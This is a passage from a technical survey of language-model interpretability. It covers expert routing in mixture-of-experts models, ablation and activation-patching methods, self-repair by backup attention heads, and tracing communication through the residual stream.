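| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64, plus 2 shared | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

For the models that choose eight experts, a value of 0.87 means that two domains typically shared seven or all eight of their top experts. The committees were smaller, with one to five members in each layer. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four members received 70.5% of the router's weight. OLMoE's committees received much less, between 14.5% and 44%.

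These figures are averages over a domain, which can hide large differences between tokens. Suppose a layer picks one expert per token. In both law and chemistry, 40% of the tokens are common words like "the" and "of", which all go to expert A. The other 60% are technical terms, spread evenly over experts B to G in law and H to M in chemistry. Expert A has the highest average in both subjects, so comparing only the top expert gives a similarity of 1, even though most tokens in each subject go to experts that the other never uses.

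Averages can hide differences between subjects even when they cover all the experts. If the router sends nouns to expert A and verbs to expert B in legal text, but does the reverse in chemistry text, each expert could still process half the words in both subjects.

A more serious problem is that Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing at the last token of each question unless they specified otherwise. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:", whatever the subject. If theirs did, the high similarity partly shows that a model routes the same word in much the same way after different questions.

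This would also explain why the result is compatible with load balancing. A router that spreads its training text evenly over 64 experts can't send nearly all the tokens of every subject to the same eight, but it can send all the "Answer:" tokens to those eight.

The researchers partly addressed the worry that their finding depends on multiple-choice questions by repeating the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. They again found small committees, with one to four experts and between 12% and 66% of the weight, but the members were mostly different. Of the 14 layers for which they list committees on web text, six had no members in common with the committee for MMLU, and only one had exactly the same committee.

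Membership also depended on $k$, the number of experts the router could choose. When the researchers reduced OLMoE's $k$ from 8 to 6, only 39% of the original members remained on the committee. Fewer than 30% remained when they raised $k$ to 12 or 16.

The committee does seem to be important. When Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed its members in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to at least 33%. In the worst case, the model answered 62% of the questions but got only 3% of the total right. Guessing among four options on the questions it answered would have got about 15% of the total right, so the model seems to have lost more than its knowledge of the subject. It may no longer have been able to produce an answer in the required form.

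The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing random experts or equally heavily used ones. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the damage comes from losing these particular experts and how much from losing any experts used this heavily.

### One expert, several unrelated jobs

Lasy and colleagues took individual experts and examined everything that leads the router to choose each one. They point out that the narrow categories in text, or "micro-domains", far outnumber the experts in a layer. "Medical text" alone includes anatomy, diseases and procedures. Each expert therefore has to handle several micro-domains, and the domain specialisation hypothesis predicts that those sharing an expert will be similar. The alternative, which they call superposed specialisation, is that an expert handles unrelated micro-domains, much as a neuron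 takes part in unrelated features under superposition.

To test whether experts specialise, researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in two models, OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they estimated how much removing each feature would affect the router's decision to choose that expert, and kept the 20 features with the largest estimated effects. A language model wrote a short description of each feature. The researchers then grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

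An expert with one coherent domain should occupy a single cluster. If the features fell into 50 equally large clusters at random, the expected number would be

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6.$$

Experts averaged 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, about two thirds of the way from the number expected for a single domain to the number expected by chance. The features that lead to one expert are somewhat related, but usually no single topic covers them. For example, one expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and to herbs and spices.

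Expecting each expert to occupy just 1 cluster is a harsh standard for the domain hypothesis, because with 50 clusters covering everything, a real medical expert might occupy three or four. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert, so experts that share a topic have to split its features, which may make each one look more mixed than it is. The cluster counts come only from the deepest layer that the researchers tested in each model. Still, these limitations seem unlikely to raise the count from three or four to 11.

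In a second test, which didn't depend on features, Lasy and colleagues updated the Mixtral analysis by running about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert and each source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. A ratio of 1 means the source was as common among the expert's tokens as it was overall. A few experts had high ratios for GitHub or ArXiv, but most ratios were close to 1 or lower. If each source had its own experts, most ratios would be near zero and a few would be very high.

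Lasy and colleagues suggest that training puts unrelated topics, such as herbs and C++, in the same expert because this reduces interference. Topics that rarely occur together can use the same neurons without interfering, whereas two branches of medicine are often active in the same sentence. They also suggest that load balancing over small batches breaks up topics. This explanation is weaker for OLMoE, whose batches contain 4 million tokens, unless its training enforced balance within smaller portions of a batch. The researchers did not train models to test either explanation.

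### What the router responds to

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain expert use through the arithmetic of the router. Let $P$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $w_i$, so that $Px$ lists the scores of all the experts. For two tokens with vectors $x$ and $y$,

$$\|Px - Py\| \le \|P\|\,\|x - y\|,$$

where $\|P\|$ is the largest factor by which $P$ can stretch a vector. Tokens with nearly the same vector must therefore get nearly the same scores. The paper proves a tighter version of this bound, based on the directions in which tokens vary most, and plots from five models fit it. Medical tokens will tend to share experts if the network gives them similar vectors by the time they reach the router. Any specialisation thus depends on how earlier layers have arranged the vectors, and researchers do not fully understand that arrangement even in dense models.

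According to the paper's abstract, similar vectors are "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the inequality shows only that they are sufficient for similar scores. In a router with 64 experts, the scores depend on at most 64 directions of a vector of 2,048 numbers, so tokens with very different vectors can get the same scores. The paper's plots contain many such pairs. Similar scores can also lead to different experts when two experts are nearly tied. When the researchers removed the directions in which tokens varied least, keeping 1,200 of the 2,048, the top-ranked expert rarely changed, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

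They also show how load balancing affects what the router can respond to. Suppose every token's vector is the sum of a part $\mu$ that all tokens share and a part of its own. If $\mu$ raised some experts' scores more than others, it would push every token towards those experts and make the load uneven. The balancing penalty therefore trains the router to let $\mu$ raise all the scores equally, which changes neither the weights nor the ranking. The router's choices then depend only on the differences between tokens. In practice this should happen only partially, because the model is also trained to predict text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that a standing committee reflects information that tokens share, such as common syntax.

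The researchers saw signs of this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing penalty, but not in Trinity Mini, which was balanced without one. The two models also used different optimisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

Context also affects which experts a word is routed to. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" was routed to many of the same experts in an everyday passage and in computer code. The overlap was smaller in later layers. An expert that seems to specialise in a word in one layer may therefore have no equivalent in later layers.

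In a harder test, the researchers took solutions by 60 reasoning models to 30 competition mathematics problems and recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models used to process them. For each solution, they listed the busiest experts that together accounted for 80% of the routing. Lists for different reasoning models' solutions to the same problem had a similarity of about 0.6, roughly the same as lists for one model's solutions to different problems. Lists for two solutions by the same model to the same problem were much more similar. Which model wrote a solution therefore affected expert use about as much as the problem did.

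This 0.6 is not directly comparable with the 0.87 from MMLU because the chance levels are very different. If all experts were equally busy, a list covering 80% of the routing would contain about 80% of the experts, and two random lists of that size would have a similarity of about 0.67. If half the experts handled 80% of the routing, the similarity expected by chance would be about 0.33. The comparison between the three kinds of pairs still holds, but 0.6 alone does not show whether the similarity is high or low.

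Expert use also changed when a model went from reading a prompt to writing an answer. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts while reading a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon, but the experts diverged once it began to answer. Cutting the last two layers from 32 experts to 12, chosen using a single handwritten paragraph, increased the model's prediction loss on prompts by less than 10%, but did much more damage when the text included the model's answers. A test on prompts alone would have made the other 20 experts seem nearly redundant. Measurements taken at the end of an exam question, like those of Wang, Xu and colleagues, may therefore be a poor guide to the experts a model uses for the answer.

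### What "specialist" can still mean

None of the three studies found that these models divide their experts by subject, but they differ on what the experts do instead. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe a core that handles reasoning and syntax, surrounded by experts with domain knowledge. They found that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" were regularly routed to committee members, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were scattered over many experts. One would also expect jargon to be scattered if no expert specialised in a subject, so this result fits Lasy and colleagues' account at least as well. The evidence that the core reasons is also thin, because routing the word "suppose" to an expert does not show that the expert handles reasoning.

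An expert can still specialise without having a single subject, but calling it "the French expert" is ambiguous. The label could mean that the expert receives a large share of the French tokens or that most of the tokens it receives are French. Suppose French makes up 5% of all tokens, and an expert receives 12.5% of all tokens but 40% of the French ones. It is 3.2 times as likely to receive a French token as an average token, but only 16% of the tokens it receives are French, because $0.4 \times 0.05 / 0.125 = 0.16$.

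Several findings that seem to show experts specialising by domain show only that certain experts matter for a task. They leave open what else the same experts do. Lasy and colleagues mention studies in which researchers removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its coding ability, found experts used more for particular languages, or switched refusals of harmful requests on and off by disabling a few experts.

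Routing preferences can also overlap. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), the router gave more weight to experts 1 and 3 on tests of grammar and to experts 3 to 5 on tests of syntax, but still spread some weight over other experts. Labelling expert 3 as only a grammar specialist or only a syntax specialist would therefore be incomplete.

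Experts can receive overlapping kinds of input and still differ in how well they fit a particular token. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, computed the main directions of the token vectors that each expert received in six models. These directions differed about as much between experts as between groups of tokens within one expert, so the experts' inputs were not clearly separated. But the set of experts that the router chose for a token fitted it better than other sets with similar workloads, which left a median of 28% more of the token's vector unexplained.

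### Models built to have specialists

Ordinary training does not reward a model for having experts that people can name, so some designers have built specialisation in. *FlexOlmo* (Shi et al., 2025) describes a model for organisations that want to contribute to a language model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains an expert on its own text, alongside a frozen copy of a public model, and the developers then combine the experts. The router's initial weights for an expert come from a numerical summary of that organisation's documents. An organisation can withdraw later by having its expert removed. In such a model, "the news expert" means specifically the expert trained on the news data, but whether it handles only news depends on the router.

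In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) named their experts after mental functions instead. Each layer has four experts modelled on networks in the human brain. They cover language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Training starts with a small set of examples labelled with the expert that should handle them, then continues on ordinary data without these labels. Removing an expert mainly harmed performance on the tasks associated with it. For example, the model did worse at mathematics without the logic expert.

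The labels matter because they fix the categories before anyone looks at the routing. A good result then shows that the training worked, but not that a model trained without labels would have divided itself the same way. Another option is to use many more experts. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which experts became easier to interpret as their number grew very large, which is what we would expect if sharing is partly due to a shortage of experts. They also note that leading open models usually have fewer experts than this.

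### A test procedure

Researchers testing whether a part specialises should choose the categories before looking at the routing. OLMoE has 1,024 experts (64 in each of 16 layers), so comparing each one with 16 kinds of text gives 16,384 pairs. At a threshold that random variation passes 1% of the time, about 164 pairs would pass even if no expert specialised. If the categories come from exploring the model, as Lasy and colleagues' features do, researchers should run the test on text that wasn't used in the exploration. They should also say whether they are claiming that the expert handles a large share of the category or that the category makes up a large share of the expert's work.

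The next step is to work out what the chosen measure would give by chance. Lasy and colleagues scored descriptions of experts by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that are identified. Their written descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts using another method. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the tests used different scoring rules and had different shares of positive cases. If that share is $p$, always answering "yes" scores $2p/(1+p)$. This is 0.67 in Herbst and colleagues' test, where half the cases were positive, and 0.26 in Lasy and colleagues' test, where 15% were. For a test of topics, a simple baseline is to shuffle the labels of whole documents and repeat the analysis. Shuffling individual tokens would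 make chance variation look too small, because neighbouring tokens tend to resemble each other.

Researchers should then check a preference for a domain at finer levels of detail. An expert that receives a lot of computer code might really specialise in brackets and semicolons. Researchers can test this by comparing the same symbols inside and outside code, and different symbols within code. If the preference depends on the symbols rather than on the domain, "code expert" is the wrong name. It also helps to analyse layers separately, and to distinguish reading from writing and top-ranked choices from lower-ranked ones, since Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found differences in all three. Béna and Goodman's modules could change from specialists to generalists between time steps, which is another reason not to rely on one average.

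Finally, the researcher should intervene on the routing. To test the supposed French expert, the researcher would block it, let the router use its next choice, and measure how well the model predicts French and other text. Blocking other experts with the same workload provides the comparison that the standing committee study lacked. The evidence is strongest if blocking the French expert harms predictions of French more than German and blocking a German expert does the reverse, because this shows that the effect isn't just due to one language being easier to disrupt.

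The other chosen experts should stay fixed during such a test. Tian and colleagues measured how much each lower-ranked expert added to the description of a token beyond what higher-ranked experts covered. When they compared the chosen experts with completely different sets, the lower-ranked choices looked worse than the alternatives in all 39 comparisons. When they kept the higher-ranked experts and replaced only one lower-ranked expert, the chosen expert looked better in all 39. The first comparison had made good choices look poor because the higher-ranked experts had already covered much of what any good candidate could add.

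Attention heads and groups of neurons have no router to intervene on, so researchers have to ablate them instead. In a team of agents, they can give one agent's task to another. If a part passes every step except the intervention, it responds selectively to certain inputs, but nobody has yet shown that the system needs that part to handle them.

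## Testing how the work is divided

A part can be active on a task without contributing to the result. Later parts may not use its output or may cancel it, or another part may supply the same information. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) searched four language models for units whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true" and "false". They then measured which of these units helped the model judge whether a statement was true. One or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the effect. Some of the other units had no effect on the model's answer even though they promoted or suppressed those words, and others made a wrong answer more likely.

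Layers also often cancel part of each other's output. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). A researcher who studied only the first of two such layers would credit it with information that the second partly removes.

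### Removing a part or swapping its output

Ablation tests a part's contribution by removing or neutralising the part and measuring how the result changes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two quantities. A part's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit (the network's raw score for a possible next token) while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the part is ablated and the rest of the network can respond. In language models the total effect is often smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a part can also break the parts that depend on it.

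Activation patching replaces a part's output with the output that the same part produced on a different prompt. Much of this research uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers measure the margin, meaning the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". They can save one attention head's output on this sentence and insert it while the model processes a sentence with other names. If the margin moves towards "Mary", the head's output carries information about the name. Tracing which later heads use that information takes further work.

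A single ablation on a single task can't show that a part has its own job, because almost any damage may impair performance on a fragile task. Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation. *Vocabulary and the Brain*, a 2016 chapter, describes some patients with brain lesions who can speak but not sing, and others who can sing but not speak. In a network, removing part A should harm the first task much more than the second, and removing part B should do the reverse. The test that blocks a French expert and then a German one has this form.

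Researchers can test for double dissociation by silencing whole subspaces of a network's activations instead of individual neurons, because two functions can occupy separate directions even if every neuron takes part in both. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) does this in small recurrent networks that report either the motion or the colour in a noisy display, depending on a cue.

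A double dissociation between two tasks is evidence of specialisation. Division of labour also requires the parts to contribute to one result, so the researcher has to check whether removing different parts causes different errors within a single task. Béna and Goodman ran this kind of test when they ablated their digit-reading modules.

### What to put in the part's place

An ablated part still has to output something, and the choice affects the result.

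| Method | Replacement | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | Zero may be far from anything the part normally outputs, which disturbs later parts |
| Mean ablation | The part's average output over a dataset | Information common to the whole dataset survives, and the average may match no real output |
| Resample ablation | The part's output on another prompt | Common information survives, and results vary with the prompt, which may bring in a wrong answer |

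Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen data, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. If every prompt is an English sentence about two people, ablating a head that supplies English grammar can appear to have no effect. This is useful to a researcher who wants to study only how the model picks the name, but it does not show that the head does nothing.

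Zero ablation is usually the harshest method in language models. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant part can push later, relevant parts outside their normal range. In the paper's experiments, preserving performance on a task required keeping more parts of the model when the rest were zeroed. In image classifiers, however, Morcos and colleagues found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean.

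Ablation can also change the network's final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the network computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger than they would otherwise be. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head in a small model, on the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The remaining contributions grew on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and about 91% under resample ablation.

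Let $S$ and $S'$ be the divisor before and after the ablation, $\ell$ the answer's logit, and $d$ the head's direct effect. If the replacement has no direct effect and no other part changes its output, the logit changes by

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell - \frac{S}{S'}\,d.$$

Suppose $\ell$ is 10, $d$ is 0.5 and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect.

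Ahmad and colleagues raise a further objection, which is that none of the three methods lets the researcher choose how much of the signal to remove. They compare pairs of statements that differ only in being true or false. If $m$ is the average of a neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one, then replacing the activation with $v$ gives a "dose" of

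$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 replaces the activation with the one from the other statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −4, which goes well past the false statement's value. On the false statement the dose is +4, so zero ablation strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. Replacing the activation with a dataset mean of 4 gives a dose of 0 on both statements in this pair. But for a pair with activations of 4.2 and 4, the same mean replaces the first statement's activation with the second's and leaves the second unchanged.

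One response is to replace the part's output with a constant found by optimisation instead of the average, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes. A simpler precaution is to repeat the experiment with a second method. If a part seems important under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, it may supply something common to all the prompts, or setting its output to zero may have disrupted the parts after it.

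### Two heads and forty points

Even a well-chosen ablation can mislead when two parts can do the same job. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with attention heads A and B in place, 88% without A, 87% without B, and 50% without both. The drops from removing each head separately add up to only 5 percentage points, but removing both together lowers accuracy by 40.

The other 35 points are the interaction between the heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the effect of removing both heads minus the effects of removing each one alone. It also equals the increase in either head's effect once the other has been removed. Removing B lowers the score by 3 points while A is present, but by 38 points after A has been removed.

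The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the whole 40 points between the heads. It takes every order in which the heads could join the system and averages what each head adds when it joins. Head A adds 37 points if it joins first, raising accuracy from 50% to 87%. If it joins second, it adds 2. The shares are therefore

$$\phi_A = \frac{(87-50)+(90-88)}{2} = 19.5, \qquad \phi_B = \frac{(88-50)+(90-87)}{2} = 20.5.$$

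These shares add up to 40 and treat the heads alike, so the redundancy no longer makes both look unimportant. But they don't show what each head did in the intact model. Both heads may have written the answer on every question, with either one being enough. Or A may have written it while B contributed a little of something else, and B wrote the answer only once A was gone. Both arrangements could produce the same four accuracies, and so the same shares. Measuring each head's direct effect in the intact model would help to distinguish them.

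Removing A lowers performance by 2 points if B is there and by 37 if it isn't, so A's share of 19.5 also can't be used to predict the effect of removing it. The shares also depend on which parts the researcher included. If a third head could also supply the answer, removing both A and B might lower performance very little, and a study of just those two would miss most of the work.

Calculating exact Shapley values soon becomes impossible as the number of parts grows. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 144 attention heads, which makes about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations. Researchers therefore have to estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

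### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. They traced how the model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task known as indirect object identification. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed all three, other heads that they called "backup name movers" contributed more.

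Gong and colleagues measured the effect again and found that removing the three name movers reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When they removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the increase in the backups' output was supporting the answer. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 before the removal, so they weren't entirely dormant.

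Another part of the recovery comes from heads that normally lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict. With the name movers gone, these heads have less to suppress. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, attributed 39% of the self-repair in this task to two such heads.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, and named it the Hydra effect. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a baseball player plays. After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late layers of neurons lowered the answer's logit less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

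Kevin Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself might occasionally break parts of a network and reward networks that tolerate the damage.

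Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on general text and found self-repair across several model families, but it was partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model's prediction even improved after the ablation. They estimated that normalisation alone could offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, but warned that the figure was rough. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

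### What the compensating parts were already doing

Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. In their account, the compensating parts respond to an ablated part exactly as they responded to it before. They tested this by changing the activation of the main "true or false" neurons in steps. If a backup switches on when a signal disappears, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it always responds in proportion to the signal, its contribution $E$ should follow a straight line:

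$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $a$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the strength of the response. A unit with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight. It opposes the main neurons in the intact model, and opposes them less as their signal weakens. Once the dose is low enough that the main neurons push the model towards the wrong answer, the counterweight pushes it towards the right one.

Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads testable on the Mary-and-John task followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. These results are good evidence against a sudden switch, though other smooth curves might fit about as well. The evidence from the larger models is also limited to a single task and to units chosen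 for their vocabulary.

The response that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers also occurs without ablation. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output often pointed in the direction of the missing contribution. The opposition grew roughly in proportion to the contribution, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' account.

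The amount of self-repair may depend on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the heads that retrieve the name in six models of the Pythia family, which all had the same training data. They split the harm $H$ that reaches the output into

$$H = D - R - B - N,$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution lost from the ablated heads, $R$ is the reduction in suppression, $B$ is the net change in the other parts' contributions, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. When $D$ was 0.5 logits, the model with 410 million parameters recovered all of it and ended slightly above its original margin. The model with 12 billion parameters still lost about 0.38.

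Most of the difference came from suppression. The small model's suppressing heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits from the margin, and the largest model's subtracted only 0.2, so the largest model had much less suppression to release. It still had useful backup heads. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.85 logits from the largest model and found that holding selected backup heads at their normal outputs raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88, even though the net change across the remaining attention heads had been only 0.07. Opposing changes in other heads may have cancelled much of the backups' contribution, but the researchers haven't tested this.

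Ablating a single head may therefore underestimate its importance less in a large model than in a small one, at least on this task. The study has only one trained model of each size, and 12 billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026.

### Covering for an absent colleague

Self-repair resembles staff covering for an absent colleague in one respect. A department may miss few deadlines while someone is away, but a manager would be wrong to conclude that the person normally does nothing.

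The network usually recovers without any part having to detect an absence. A closer comparison is a finance director who always cuts the sales forecast in half. If a salesperson's absence lowers the forecast by 10 units, the director's figure falls by only 5, although nobody has compensated for the absence. Counterweights and suppressing heads work much like this, while normalisation doesn't involve another part changing its output.

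The share due to normalisation varies between experiments. Rushing and Nanda put it at roughly 30%, but Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5% in the cases they checked. Ahmad's group had mostly swapped a signal for its opposite instead of removing it, and a swap need not make the residual stream smaller.

Some backup heads do act more like workers covering for a colleague. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a task can leave a signal in the residual stream until some head performs it, like a letter in a shared in-tray. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. Even then, the backups were responding to an unfinished task, not to a missing head. The account probably doesn't cover every kind of head, since they noticed that other heads don't seem to make up for the loss of some basic ones, such as those that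 attend to the previous token.

The comparison can be more literal in other systems. If a researcher blocks one expert in a mixture-of-experts model, the router can send that expert's tokens to another expert. In a team of agents, one agent can see that another hasn't replied.

### Mistaken conclusions and how to expose them

The most obvious mistake is to treat a small effect from a single ablation as proof that a part is idle. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can look identical when each head is measured in the intact model. To tell them apart, a researcher can remove the suspected main parts first, then ablate the head again and see whether its effect has grown. Ranking GPT-2 small's heads by this growth placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best ranking based on the intact model did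 so 67% of the time. The method only works if the researcher already knows which main parts to remove. It also did less well elsewhere. Across four kinds of mechanism, the average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12.

Researchers can also mislabel a head by naming it after the one task on which they studied it. Rushing and Nanda saw "backup" name movers copying names in more general text without any ablation, so "backup" describes their role in only one type of sentence. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with sets of heads whose removal makes a model's language resemble a particular form of aphasia. The sets found on a Cinderella task and a sandwich task shared some heads, but a set that produced the intended impairment on one task rarely did so on the other. Researchers can test a name by ablating the same heads on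 other tasks and on ordinary text. If the name is right, the damage should appear wherever the model needs that function and be much smaller elsewhere.

A third mistake is to test a role only on the data used to find it. As with experts, some of the many candidate heads will pass by chance. Researchers should first fix the heads, their supposed role and the size of the ablation, then test on new prompts. Gupta and colleagues did this for several experiments, choosing heads on 1,000 prompts and testing them on another 2,000. But both sets came from the same 30 sentence templates, so the test shows that the result holds for new combinations of names but doesn't show whether it holds for new wording. A stronger check would be to leave some templates out when choosing the heads and test on those.

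## Tracing communication between parts

One part of a network communicates with another when the second reads and uses information that the first wrote. A part can affect another without passing it any information, as when normalisation enlarges the remaining contributions after an ablation. Information can also be present without being communicated; for example, a probe may find the subject of a sentence in a head's output even though nothing later in the network depends on it.

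To show that two parts communicate, a researcher has to find what the first part writes and what reads it, change only the path between the two parts, and check that the receiver's behaviour changes as predicted. Kevin Wang and colleagues did this for the sentence about Mary and John. The right answer is the name that appears only once. Some heads in the middle of GPT-2 small attend to the second "John" and write information about the repeated name into the stream. The name mover heads seemed to use this information to avoid attending to "John".

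Ordinary activation patching can't confirm that link, because it puts the sender's altered output where every later part can read it. Path patching alters the input of one receiver only. This is possible because the stream is a sum. If $x$ is the receiver's normal input, $s$ is the sender's contribution to it and $s^*$ is the sender's contribution on a different prompt, the researcher gives the receiver

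$$x^* = x - s + s^*$$

and gives every other part the original $x$. When Wang and colleagues did this, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to "John". That is more specific evidence than a mere drop in accuracy.

Path patching measures only the direct path from a sender to a receiver. Suppose swapping a sender's output everywhere lowers the margin by 4 logits, but swapping it only in one receiver's input lowers the margin by 1. The sender may also affect the answer through other receivers, through parts that relay its information, or by adding to the answer directly. The researcher has to test these paths too, and their separate effects may not add up to 4, for the same reason that the effects of removing two redundant heads don't add up.

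### The residual stream as a shared channel

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave researchers the now standard picture of the residual stream as a channel between layers. If $x_0$ is a token's initial vector and $o_i$ is the output that an earlier part $i$ added to it, then a later part that reads the stream through a matrix $W$ receives

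$$W\Big(x_0 + \sum_i o_i\Big) = Wx_0 + \sum_i W o_i.$$

Leaving normalisation aside, if a part reads the residual stream through a matrix $W$, the output $o_i$ of part $i$ reaches it directly only if $W o_i$ is not zero. The experts in one layer of a mixture-of-experts model all read the stream before any of them writes to it, so none can use another's output until a later layer. The members of a "standing committee" within a layer therefore can't exchange information about the token they are processing.

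The parts of a model also write more dimensions to the channel than it has. In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer, 128 dimensions per head and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the heads write $32 \times 32 \times 128 = 131{,}072$ dimensions in total, which is 32 times the stream's width. The heads of a single layer could fill the stream, so the outputs of heads in different layers must overlap. The neurons also write to the same stream.

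Overlap means that a head also picks up irrelevant output from other heads. If two heads use unrelated sets of 128 directions out of 4,096, the one reading receives on average 1/32 of the squared length of what the other writes. That is harmless from one head, but a head in the last layer reads from 992 earlier heads. If each wrote a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the last head would receive noise with a squared length of about 31, compared with 1 for the relevant contribution. If it read along only one direction, the noise would fall to about 0.24. Real heads don't write at random, and many write little on any given token, but the calculation shows why a network might benefit from narrow channels.

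### Low-rank channels

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found narrow channels of this kind. In the models they studied, earlier layers wrote features into low-rank subspaces of the stream, meaning small sets of directions, and later layers read them from there. Because these subspaces were so narrow, the model copied the right item less reliably when many items in the context shared one. The total width of the stream is therefore a poor guide to how much two particular parts can exchange.

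The channels also left traces in the weights. One way to score the connection between a sender and a receiver, which Elhage and colleagues used, is

$$C = \frac{\|W_R W_S\|_F}{\|W_R\|_F\,\|W_S\|_F},$$

where $W_S$ is the matrix through which the sender writes, $W_R$ is the matrix through which the receiver reads, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two heads that each use 128 unrelated directions equally strongly, $C$ is about 0.016 in the model above. If they share exactly one direction, it rises only to about 0.017, so a perfectly good channel would be hard to notice.

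Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. In the example, the two pieces that share a direction would score 1, while an unrelated pair would typically score about 0.016. Using this method, they could predict from the weights alone several interactions between heads in different layers that earlier researchers had described. Weights show that two parts can communicate, but finding out whether they do so on a particular prompt still requires changing what passes between them.

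### Attribution graphs

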